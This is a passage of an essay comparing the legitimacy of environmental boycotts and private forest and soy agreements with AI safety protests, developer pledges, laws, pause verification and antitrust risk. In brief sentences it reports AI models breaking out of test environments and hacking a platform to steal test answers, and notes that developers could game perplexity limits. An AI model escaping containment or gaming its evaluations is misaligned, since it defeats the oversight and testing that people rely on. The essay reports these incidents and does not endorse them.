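The last reply is that some people affected by a decision have no vote in the state that makes it. Clearing the Amazon warms the climate for everyone, but only Brazilians can vote in Brazil. Lechterman and colleagues suggest that international boycotts may need less justification because there is no global democracy for them to bypass.

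However, a Brazilian farmer has no vote in Germany either, and usually has far less buying power than the Germans who boycott Brazilian soy. In one of Hussain's examples, American Jews organised a large tourist boycott of Mexico after it voted for a 1975 United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism. Palestinians had much less money and could not have put similar pressure on governments that voted against it. People without votes need another way to be heard, but boycotts mostly provide one to those who already have money.

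MacDonald and Barry accept that consumers often misunderstand conditions in other countries. They think consumers should look for more information and hold off if they can't find good grounds for acting. Campaigners can also make serious mistakes close to home, as Greenpeace did over the Brent Spar.

Matsuo proposes a middle position that keeps Hussain's first two conditions but drops the ones that tie every campaign to legislation. Campaigners would have to say whose interests they represent, contribute to public debate, give accurate information and avoid disproportionate harm. This position is more reasonable than Hussain's because some worthwhile changes should not become law. People can object to a sexist advertisement, for instance, without wanting the state to ban it.

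Hassoun puts more weight on results, arguing that where institutions are unjust, people may pursue changes that really do good, even by undemocratic means, provided they respect other moral limits. Believing that a campaign does good is not enough, which makes the condition demanding in practice. Researchers took years to work out whether the cattle agreements had saved any forest.

### How private schemes come to be accepted

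In *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) examine how people come to accept a private rule in practice, whereas the philosophers ask whether people ought to accept one. They study schemes that, like the FSC, track responsibly made products along the supply chain. They consider such a scheme politically legitimate when companies, campaigners and others form a community that accepts "shared rule as appropriate and justified".

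They describe three phases through which a scheme might reach that point. Acceptance depends partly on a "logic of consequences", in which people ask what they will gain or lose. A retailer that prefers certified wood because it fears protests follows this logic. As a scheme moves through the phases, acceptance depends more on a "logic of appropriateness", in which people follow the rules because they think it is right. A company at that stage might still dislike a particular standard, but it would argue for changing the standard within the scheme rather than leave.

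One way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when the incentives change. The soy traders left the moratorium when it threatened their tax breaks. Some managers may have believed in it, but apparently not enough to give up the tax breaks. If Bernstein and Cashore are right, a private rule that people accept as appropriate should also last longer, because they have a reason to keep following it when it becomes expensive.

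Acceptance of a private standard is limited evidence that it is fair. A logger may go along with it because every large buyer demands it, and people outside the scheme may never get the chance to object. Demands for legitimacy also grow as private rules spread. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2015) links growing demands for legitimacy to states and campaign groups now looking beyond national governments for social justice and environmental protection.

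### Votes in the FSC and the MSC

The FSC tries to build fair procedure into its constitution. Its members belong to economic, environmental and social chambers, each with a third of the votes, so companies can't outvote campaigners and unions. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. If a chamber had 300 members from rich countries and 100 from poor ones, and all counted equally within their own group, each member from a poor country would have three times the voting weight of one from a rich country.

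A board of trustees governs the MSC, with advice from technical and stakeholder bodies. The MSC has no voting members, so a fishing community that dislikes a standard can't join and vote to change it. The community can comment on the standard or file an objection, but objections are costly and rarely succeed.

The FSC clearly does better on fair procedure. But critics cited by Hassoun think it gives business too much power. They say that loggers should not sit on its board, let alone have equal voting rights in its assembly, because companies that log old-growth forest can get its label. Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, also argue that companies in such schemes should leave policymaking to political campaign groups and others that meet certain standards of representation. They think companies should answer to the people they affect and should not be in a position to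 hold others to account.

Excluding companies from writing the rules would limit their influence, but it could make the legitimacy of campaign groups a bigger problem. Most of these groups are not elected by the people whose forests they discuss, so they would have to show that they represent someone. Companies may also be less likely to join a scheme if they have to follow its rules but can't help write them.

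It is hard to tell whether voting leads to better results. Hassoun says that people could instead support a less inclusive scheme if it protected forests better, and mentions the American timber industry's SFI as a possibility. In Chile, however, the FSC did better than the industry's own label, and campaigners' votes may have helped keep the FSC's rules strict. But the suspension of the MSC's mackerel certificates suggests that a scheme without such votes can be strict too.

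### The Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement

On May 18, 2010, nine environmental groups and 21 forestry companies announced a deal over Canada's northern forest. According to Greenpeace's *Canadian boreal forest which is under threat from logging*, the groups agreed to suspend their boycott campaigns against AbitibiBowater, Kruger and other companies. The two sides were to plan conservation across 70 million hectares, about twice the area of Germany.

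First Nations live in much of that forest, but they did not negotiate the deal. *The Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement* (2010) lists only environmental groups and forestry companies as parties. A later account, World Resources Institute's *A Landmark Agreement to Save Canada’s Boreal Forest*, says First Nations also signed, but the agreement's own list contradicts this. Within two days of the deal, Paley's *Boreal Forest Conflicts Far From Over* (2010) reported that the signatories had shut First Nations out. *Peace in the forest or smouldering conflict?*, a critique on the website of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, called for "Reclaiming the 'Right to Negotiate for Ourselves'".

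The signatories knew that they needed First Nations to take part. In their announcement, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Canadian forest industry and environmental groups sign world's largest conservation agreement* (2010), they recognised First Nation governments as decision makers within their jurisdictions and acknowledged that the constitution protects aboriginal and treaty rights. They also said that they had begun meeting First Nations, provinces and local communities to seek their "full participation". But the campaigners and companies had already agreed on the goals, so anyone who joined at that stage would have much less influence than if they had helped to write the plan.

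Greenpeace left the agreement in December 2012, accusing Resolute Forest Products of building logging roads in areas that were supposed to be off limits. It later withdrew the accusation, according to a hostile opinion piece on Timberbiz, a timber industry site. The campaign group Canopy left on April 17, 2013. Its founder, Nicole Rycroft, said that "not one hectare of forest" had been protected in almost three years, according to Watershed Sentinel's *Conservation Group Canopy Withdraws From Boreal Forest Agreement With Industry*. Canopy said it could do more by influencing what large companies bought. Brooks (2013) of Greenpeace wrote in *Boreal Agreement loses key signatory as Canopy departs* that the agreement was no longer a credible tool for conservation.

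Leaving First Nations out was probably a practical mistake as well as an unfair one. Companies could promise not to log, and campaigners could call off a boycott, but lasting protection also depended on governments. In the Great Bear Rainforest, First Nations and the province made the main decisions themselves, and the result became law. The two cases differ in other ways, and the boreal signatories also fell out, so exclusion can't explain the whole failure. Still, a private deal seems unlikely to work if it excludes people whose consent it will need later.

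### The soy growers' complaint

The growers' objection to the Soy Moratorium is weak as a legal claim. A buyer doesn't need a statute to turn down a seller, and Brazil's Supreme Court has upheld the moratorium.

The complaint is much stronger as one about democracy. The moratorium fails at least two of Hussain's conditions. Brazil's legislators had already addressed the issue in the Forest Code, and the traders refused soy even from land that owners had cleared legally. The process was also not very representative, because the working group ran the moratorium without the growers. The moratorium also arose from an international campaign, which raises Hussain's worry about people in one country shaping conduct in another.

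The traders' large market share makes the problem worse, because a grower they turned away had few other buyers. Lechterman and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence when companies, rather than consumers, boycott. Moriarty and Hussain would say that the traders had become "supervising authorities" over farmers, when they should have answered to the people affected.

When a pledge covers nearly the whole market, less of the activity it restricts moves to companies that haven't signed. But such a pledge also most resembles a law, and the people it binds are least able to avoid it. The most effective pledges therefore have the greatest need for fair procedure.

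However, the growers had less to complain about than their statement suggests. Bouças describes a study which found that the Forest Code already prohibited most of the clearing farmers did after July 2008, and that only 739,000 hectares were legally cleared and available for soy. Soy planting more than tripled under the moratorium, on land cleared before 2008. The growers' case is strongest for owners of legally cleared land and for people who could still legally clear forest but knew that the main traders would refuse the crop. It is much weaker for farmers who cleared land illegally.

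Giving growers seats in the working group would have addressed part of the complaint. It might also have produced a weaker rule, since many growers objected to any restriction beyond what the law required. Campaigners who think protecting the forest mattered more than getting the growers' consent should acknowledge that they are justifying the rule by its results.

### Lobbying and lawsuits

Lobbying can fail the same tests. Rich and well-organised groups have more influence over legislation, and they don't have to represent the people who must obey it. Lechterman and colleagues cite Gilens and Page (2014), who found that American business interests have disproportionate influence over public affairs compared with ordinary citizens and mass-based groups. Hussain's objection to unequal market power therefore applies to much lawmaking too.

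A law may also bind people abroad who had no vote on it. The American ban on illegal timber fits Hussain's rule for campaigns across borders, because it relies on the source country's own laws. The EU Deforestation Regulation does not, because it can also shut out products from legally cleared land, and Brazilian farmers could not vote for the European legislators who passed it. If the Soy Moratorium is illegitimate because it overrode Brazil's decision to allow some clearing, much the same objection applies to the European law.

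Lawmaking does have one important advantage, in that voters can remove the people who made a law. Brazil's soy growers could not vote out Greenpeace or Cargill, but they did persuade legislators in the state of Mato Grosso to penalise the moratorium. Although this was itself successful lobbying by an organised industry, voters in the state can replace those legislators at the next election.

Lawsuits that enforce statutes can uphold earlier democratic decisions against officials who would prefer to ignore them, although they look even less democratic at first. In the spotted owl case, Judge Dwyer, who was unelected, stopped timber sales at the request of groups that had no duty to represent the mill towns. But he was enforcing statutes that an elected Congress had passed. He had to give reasons, the government could defend itself and appeal, and Congress could have changed the law.

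People left out of a private agreement can also go to court, without permission from the companies or campaigners who made it. First Nations were not included in the negotiations over the boreal agreement, which had caribou protection as one of its main aims. In September 2010, four months after the agreement, a group of First Nations in Alberta sued the Canadian government for doing too little to protect woodland caribou and their habitat, according to DW.

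## AI safety campaigns against companies and for legislation so far

AI safety campaigners have pressed both companies and governments. Many of their protests took place outside the offices of frontier AI developers but asked for a law or a treaty. By early December 2026, no protest had clearly changed how a developer trains its models. Developers had made many safety promises but had missed or weakened several. California, New York and the European Union had adopted binding rules, but the evidence links them more closely to lobbyists, experts and officials than to protesters.

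### Copying the cage-free campaigns

In 2023 some AI safety advocates proposed copying the animal welfare groups that had persuaded grocers and restaurant chains to go cage-free. Lewis Bollard of the funder Open Philanthropy counted about 3,000 company policies that animal advocates had won in ten years. The AI safety advocates proposed a non-profit whose full-time staff would press particular companies for particular changes, first through friendly meetings and then, if those failed, through bad publicity. AI safety already had policy experts and a few tiny protest groups, but hardly anyone in between.

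Even people who liked the idea saw two obstacles. First, cage-free eggs add a limited cost, whereas a developer could lose far more by falling behind in AI than from any campaign. Second, campaigners could ask a grocer to meet an existing egg standard, but nobody had yet agreed on what an AI safety audit should contain.

Watchdog groups took up part of the plan by publishing scorecards. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Midas Project tracked whether companies had kept the promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It is hard to show that a low grade changed a company's conduct, because new disclosure laws were pushing developers in the same direction.

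Consumer boycotts offer even less evidence. QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, objected mainly to OpenAI's political and military ties, so it didn't test whether a boycott can make a company train its models more safely.

### What developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. That September Anthropic published a policy of pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set limits on risk and not to develop or release a model that would exceed them. Governments had asked for the White House and Seoul promises, at a time when AI protests were still very small.

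Google missed a deadline in March 2025 when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document that describes a model and its testing. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but it hadn't appeared a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Google said it had tested Gemini before release, so the complaint was mostly about disclosure. OpenAI had also been weeks late in publishing the equivalent document for its Deep Research model.

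In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, as the protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) complained in an invitation to a march. The group also accused OpenAI of weakening its commitments while restructuring as a for-profit corporation.

Some promises are hard to judge because the company decides whether they apply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the "critical" risk level at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved but did not confirm whether it had reached that level. Home Depot could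 similarly decide whether its promise about "endangered" forests applied.

The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. French President Emmanuel Macron led the initiative, so it is better evidence of diplomacy than of campaign pressure.

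### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause in AI development, targeted Google over a missing model card. It complained in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google's AI lab had broken the Seoul commitments. Google published its first safety report on the model almost a month after releasing it. According to PauseAI, Google later added a mention of outside testers but would not say whether governments were among them, even when reporters asked.

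Google did not let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. British members of PauseAI emailed their MPs, and in August 2025, 60 lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

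*One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its own work, suggests that the letter helped bring this about. The only evidence is the order of events, and Google had faced critical press coverage before the letter. Still, the letter is probably the best candidate so far for a successful AI safety campaign against a company. The request was easy to grant and check, and Google had already promised something close to it.

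### Protests outside company offices

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Reichstadter asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI, and ended the fast after 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted for about a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi made a narrower demand, asking DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly to halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

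Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate hunger strikers in several countries had tried to sway governments, while these two strikers pressured companies.

Stop The AI Race, which Trazzi helps organise, has held marches in San Francisco calling for a conditional pause. Nearly 200 people marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, according to Futurism. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reports that "hundreds" walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11. Sloan (2026), who took part in a march, praises the demand as unusually elegant in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and says he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

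A conditional pledge keeps a company from being disadvantaged by behaving well when its rivals don't. But it also lets a chief executive agree without changing anything, as long as one rival refuses. Critics of Trazzi's hunger strike argued that the companies would almost certainly not all agree unless the US government told them to.

On October 20 a new group called Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised a walkout in 50 American cities. In San Francisco about two dozen people stood outside an OpenAI office, but they were campaigning for legislation. They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it (KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026)).

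On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Some wanted the companies themselves to impose the ban (KQED, 2026, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*).

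In New York the same day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the Nasdaq building. Their main complaint was that pension funds would end up holding overpriced AI shares (Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*).

AI safety campaigners disagree about blockades. PauseAI's American branch rejects breaking the law, and its leader, Holly Elmore, told Fortune (2026) that she had expelled Stop AI's founders over the issue.

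Four days after the blockade, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which Callender said would end the strike. Anthropic could meet two of them, by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products or by halting all AI development and spending at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two others, by ratifying a treaty that stops AI development or by using executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States. The other four concerned matters such as Callender's health and a collapse of civil infrastructure.

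Callender also asked Californians to call their governor's office and demand a special legislative session. The fast was in its tenth day on December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

| Campaign | Where | Who was supposed to act | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' letter, August 2025 | Britain | Google DeepMind | Keep the Seoul commitments |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The companies | Stop, or promise to stop if others do |
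| Marches, March and July 2026 | Developers' San Francisco offices | Chief executives | Promise to pause if others do |
| Walkout, October 2026 | OpenAI and 50 cities | Congress | A freeze and new rules |
| Blockade, November 2026 | Anthropic | Companies and governments | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
| Hunger strike from November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, California or the federal government | A warning label, a halt or a treaty |

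Most of these protests were small. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, from under 50 people to about 300 at a London march in February 2026. Attendance in San Francisco has not grown steadily. Hundreds marched in July, but only about two dozen people came to a rally in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and about as many came to the October walkout.

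### What companies did after the protests

Trazzi came closest to getting the requested answer. At Davos in January 2026, four months after the hunger strike, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race. But Hassabis may have held this view before the strike, and his remark doesn't commit Google to anything.

On July 28, seventeen days after the San Francisco march, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan connects the statement to alarm about the Hugging Face hack and to worries about recursive self-improvement. The hack is a much more obvious cause than the march, though the march could have encouraged some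 people to sign.

In September Amodei went further and endorsed slowing the AI race. A Stop The AI Race march took place a few days later, so this march, at least, can't have been the reason (Barmann 2026, in *Tuesday Morning Topline*).

On November 30, a week into Callender's hunger strike, Amodei said Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models to help develop their successors, and it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Both the hunger strike and the blockade were about recursive self-improvement, which the 14-day wait is meant to slow.

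Other explanations for the delay are at least as good as the protest, although the timing is suggestive. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company needed time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Some employees were also reportedly losing confidence in Anthropic's ability to balance safety with its duty to shareholders. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company had already told investors that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. The six-week delay was also far shorter than the protesters wanted.

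### Laws and government orders

Four public measures matter most to frontier AI developers, although only the first two are laws in their own right.

| Measure | What it contains | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
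| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a serious incident | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, covering transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, severe risks | Published in July 2025; fines under the Act possible since August 2026 |
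| US executive order of June 2026 | A voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Government refusing to release details as of early November |

SB 53 makes some of the developers' promises legally enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer doesn't follow its own published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish and explain the change within 30 days.

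Campaigners have a strong claim to some credit for SB 53, because three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill and lobbied for it. It was their second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company already published a safety framework, so the law would cost it less than it would cost rivals that did not, much as in Lyon and Salant's model. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act separately, but negotiations with the governor brought it closer to California's law.

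In Europe, independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies and campaign groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but must still obey the AI Act. Transformer credits safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies with the Act's requirements for transparency and for testing models by attacking them to find weaknesses. It credits other insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded.

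PauseAI UK has also tried to influence legislators. It proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent all members of parliament a memo and drafted some of the speeches. This is good evidence that it influenced the debate, but the debate did not produce a law. The group costs about £100,000 a year to run. By comparison, Leading the Future, a network of American political committees that supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

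The American executive order creates no licensing requirement by its own terms, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But the administration has used other powers to hold models back. On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for such powers. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until July 1.

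Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, according to Nolan. These were the strongest restrictions any government had placed on American models, and the models' capabilities explain them better than any protest does.

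## Which route suits AI safety

Home Depot and the soy traders had a lot to lose from bad publicity, and they could meet campaigners' demands by changing what they bought. Frontier AI developers also care about their reputations, but much of what safety campaigners want would cost them far more. Pressure on companies therefore suits demands that are cheap to meet and that outsiders can check, such as publishing test results or admitting independent evaluators. A long pause in training probably needs a law or a treaty, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to pause together may break antitrust law. Pressure on companies can still help to pass laws if it leads developers to lobby for rules they already follow.

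### Customers, employees and shareholders

OpenAI looks like the easiest target for a consumer boycott because ChatGPT is a household name and subscribers can switch to a rival in minutes. Anthropic depends more on business customers, and Google would still earn money from search advertising if it lost all its Gemini subscribers.

A boycott of one developer also helps its competitors. German motorists who avoided Shell could buy petrol from companies that weren't about to sink an oil platform. But someone who leaves OpenAI because it keeps training more capable models will probably pay another company that does the same.

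Campaigners could instead press the businesses that buy AI, much as environmental campaigners pressed Home Depot, a retailer, over logging. A bank with a well-known brand could require outside testing in its contract with a developer. This would probably work best for harms the bank might suffer, such as leaks of its data. It would work less well for a pause, because business customers want the capabilities that campaigners are trying to slow down.

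Employees may have more influence than customers, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. But the employees who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement turned to the government instead of their employers. They acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

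Shareholders can do little at Anthropic. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of the board, and that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Home Depot's investors could outvote the board on deforestation in 2022, but at Anthropic a resolution opposed by the co-founders' company would get at most 49.9 percent, even if every other shareholder supported it.

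A losing resolution can still embarrass a company, as the one at Home Depot did in 1999. Anthropic's structure also protects it from investors who want it to spend less on safety, so campaigners might not gain if ordinary shareholders had more power.

### The price of testing and the price of a pause

A company has a reason to give in when resisting a campaign would cost more than conceding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has $30 billion a year in revenue and keeps half after paying to run its models. Losing 1 percent of its customers for a year would then cost it $150 million.

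| Demand | Cost to the developer | Customers a campaign must drive away for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of every new model | $60 million | 0.4% |
| A six-month pause that its main rivals join | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| A six-month pause alone | $6 billion | 40% |

The last row covers the case where a fifth of customers leave for a more capable rival and stay away for two years. The German boycott of Shell shows that a 10 percent loss is conceivable, but the boycott lasted only weeks.

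Developers sometimes pause alone for their own reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week delay in November also followed worries about security and alignment. A campaign might make pauses like these a little longer, but there is no sign yet that one could make a company pause when it didn't already think it needed to.

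### Developers that no campaign reaches

In the soy example, once most of the market had signed a pledge, each extra buyer that joined could save some forest. By contrast, the value of a pause in AI development depends mostly on the most advanced developer that doesn't join.

Suppose the developers that join a pause stop for *t* months and the best outsider is *g* months behind them. The outsider catches up after *g* months and then moves ahead, so the pause delays more capable AI by

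delay = the smaller of *t* and *g*

If the pause lasts twelve months and the outsider is three months behind, the delay is three months, even if the outsider has a tiny market share. The formula probably understates the delay somewhat. Outsiders learn from the leaders' research and can train on the answers of the leaders' models, so they may slow down when the leaders stop.

This problem affects safety testing less, because a developer that finds and fixes a dangerous fault makes its own model safer, whatever its rivals do.

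Open-weight models are especially hard to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer that gives in to a campaign can stop publishing new models, but it can't recall the ones it has already published.

AI laws can leave gaps too. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the European Union to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final Act exempts some freely licensed systems, though not those it classes as high-risk. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exceptions in California's SB 1047.

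Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and a march in San Francisco puts little pressure on them, just as a boycott in Berlin puts little pressure on a Brazilian butcher. An American law can't stop them from training models in China either. Only their own government can do that, perhaps under a treaty. Chinese competition also makes an American law harder to pass, because the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead.

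### What outsiders can verify

The soy traders could enforce their promise because Brazil's government was already photographing the Amazon from space. Nobody has an equivalent view of what happens inside AI companies, although the companies have let a few outsiders in.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers had a high level of access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions. Still, the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument, and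 METR itself thought much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic has offered more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is a good demand for campaigners to make of other developers, because meeting it takes fairly few resources and anyone can see whether a company has done so. But a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, which is a reason to seek a law later.

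A pause would be much harder to check, because a company can keep improving its models under another name. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of computing power a pause should restrict. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Timber campaigners defined "endangered" forest only after hundreds of companies had promised to avoid it, so it makes sense to settle the definition for a pause before companies commit to one.

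### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

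Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the words that really come next in a test text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

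perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the right word a 10 percent chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it a 20 percent chance would have a perplexity of 5. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback.

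Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), shows why this omission matters. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

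Kaplan's other objections are that developers could make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. That shift would be displacement, as when soy farming pushes ranchers into the forest. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

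Outside researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar view two days before Kaplan, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their extreme example of cheating, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives some words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the company's training code and data.

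They also worry about an "overhang". If researchers keep discovering better training methods while a limit is in force, a company that later breaks the limit can use all of them at once and quickly make up the lost time. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

The proposal has much the same gaps as Home Depot's promise. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Campaigners could usefully press OpenAI for those details now, while it is asking for public support.

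### Antitrust law

Even a well-designed agreement could get the companies into legal trouble. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are suing under the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

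The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a "narrow waiver" from the government. The plaintiffs treat this statement as proof that the companies knew the risk.

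Executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to do anything, so such praise is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs have a better argument in OpenAI's confirmation that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes this as work on safety issues, but working together on safety doesn't necessarily mean agreeing on how fast to develop AI. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), the case was at an early stage on October 3, and the court had not yet certified a class.

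Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object if a company decides by itself to slow down, or if companies ask Congress for regulation. They object to a private agreement among competitors. The Soy Moratorium was effective because of that kind of agreement, and Brazil's antitrust authority investigated the soy traders for it too. The suit could also make executives wary of promising to pause if their rivals do, as Stop The AI Race asks, because such a promise might look like an offer to make such an agreement.

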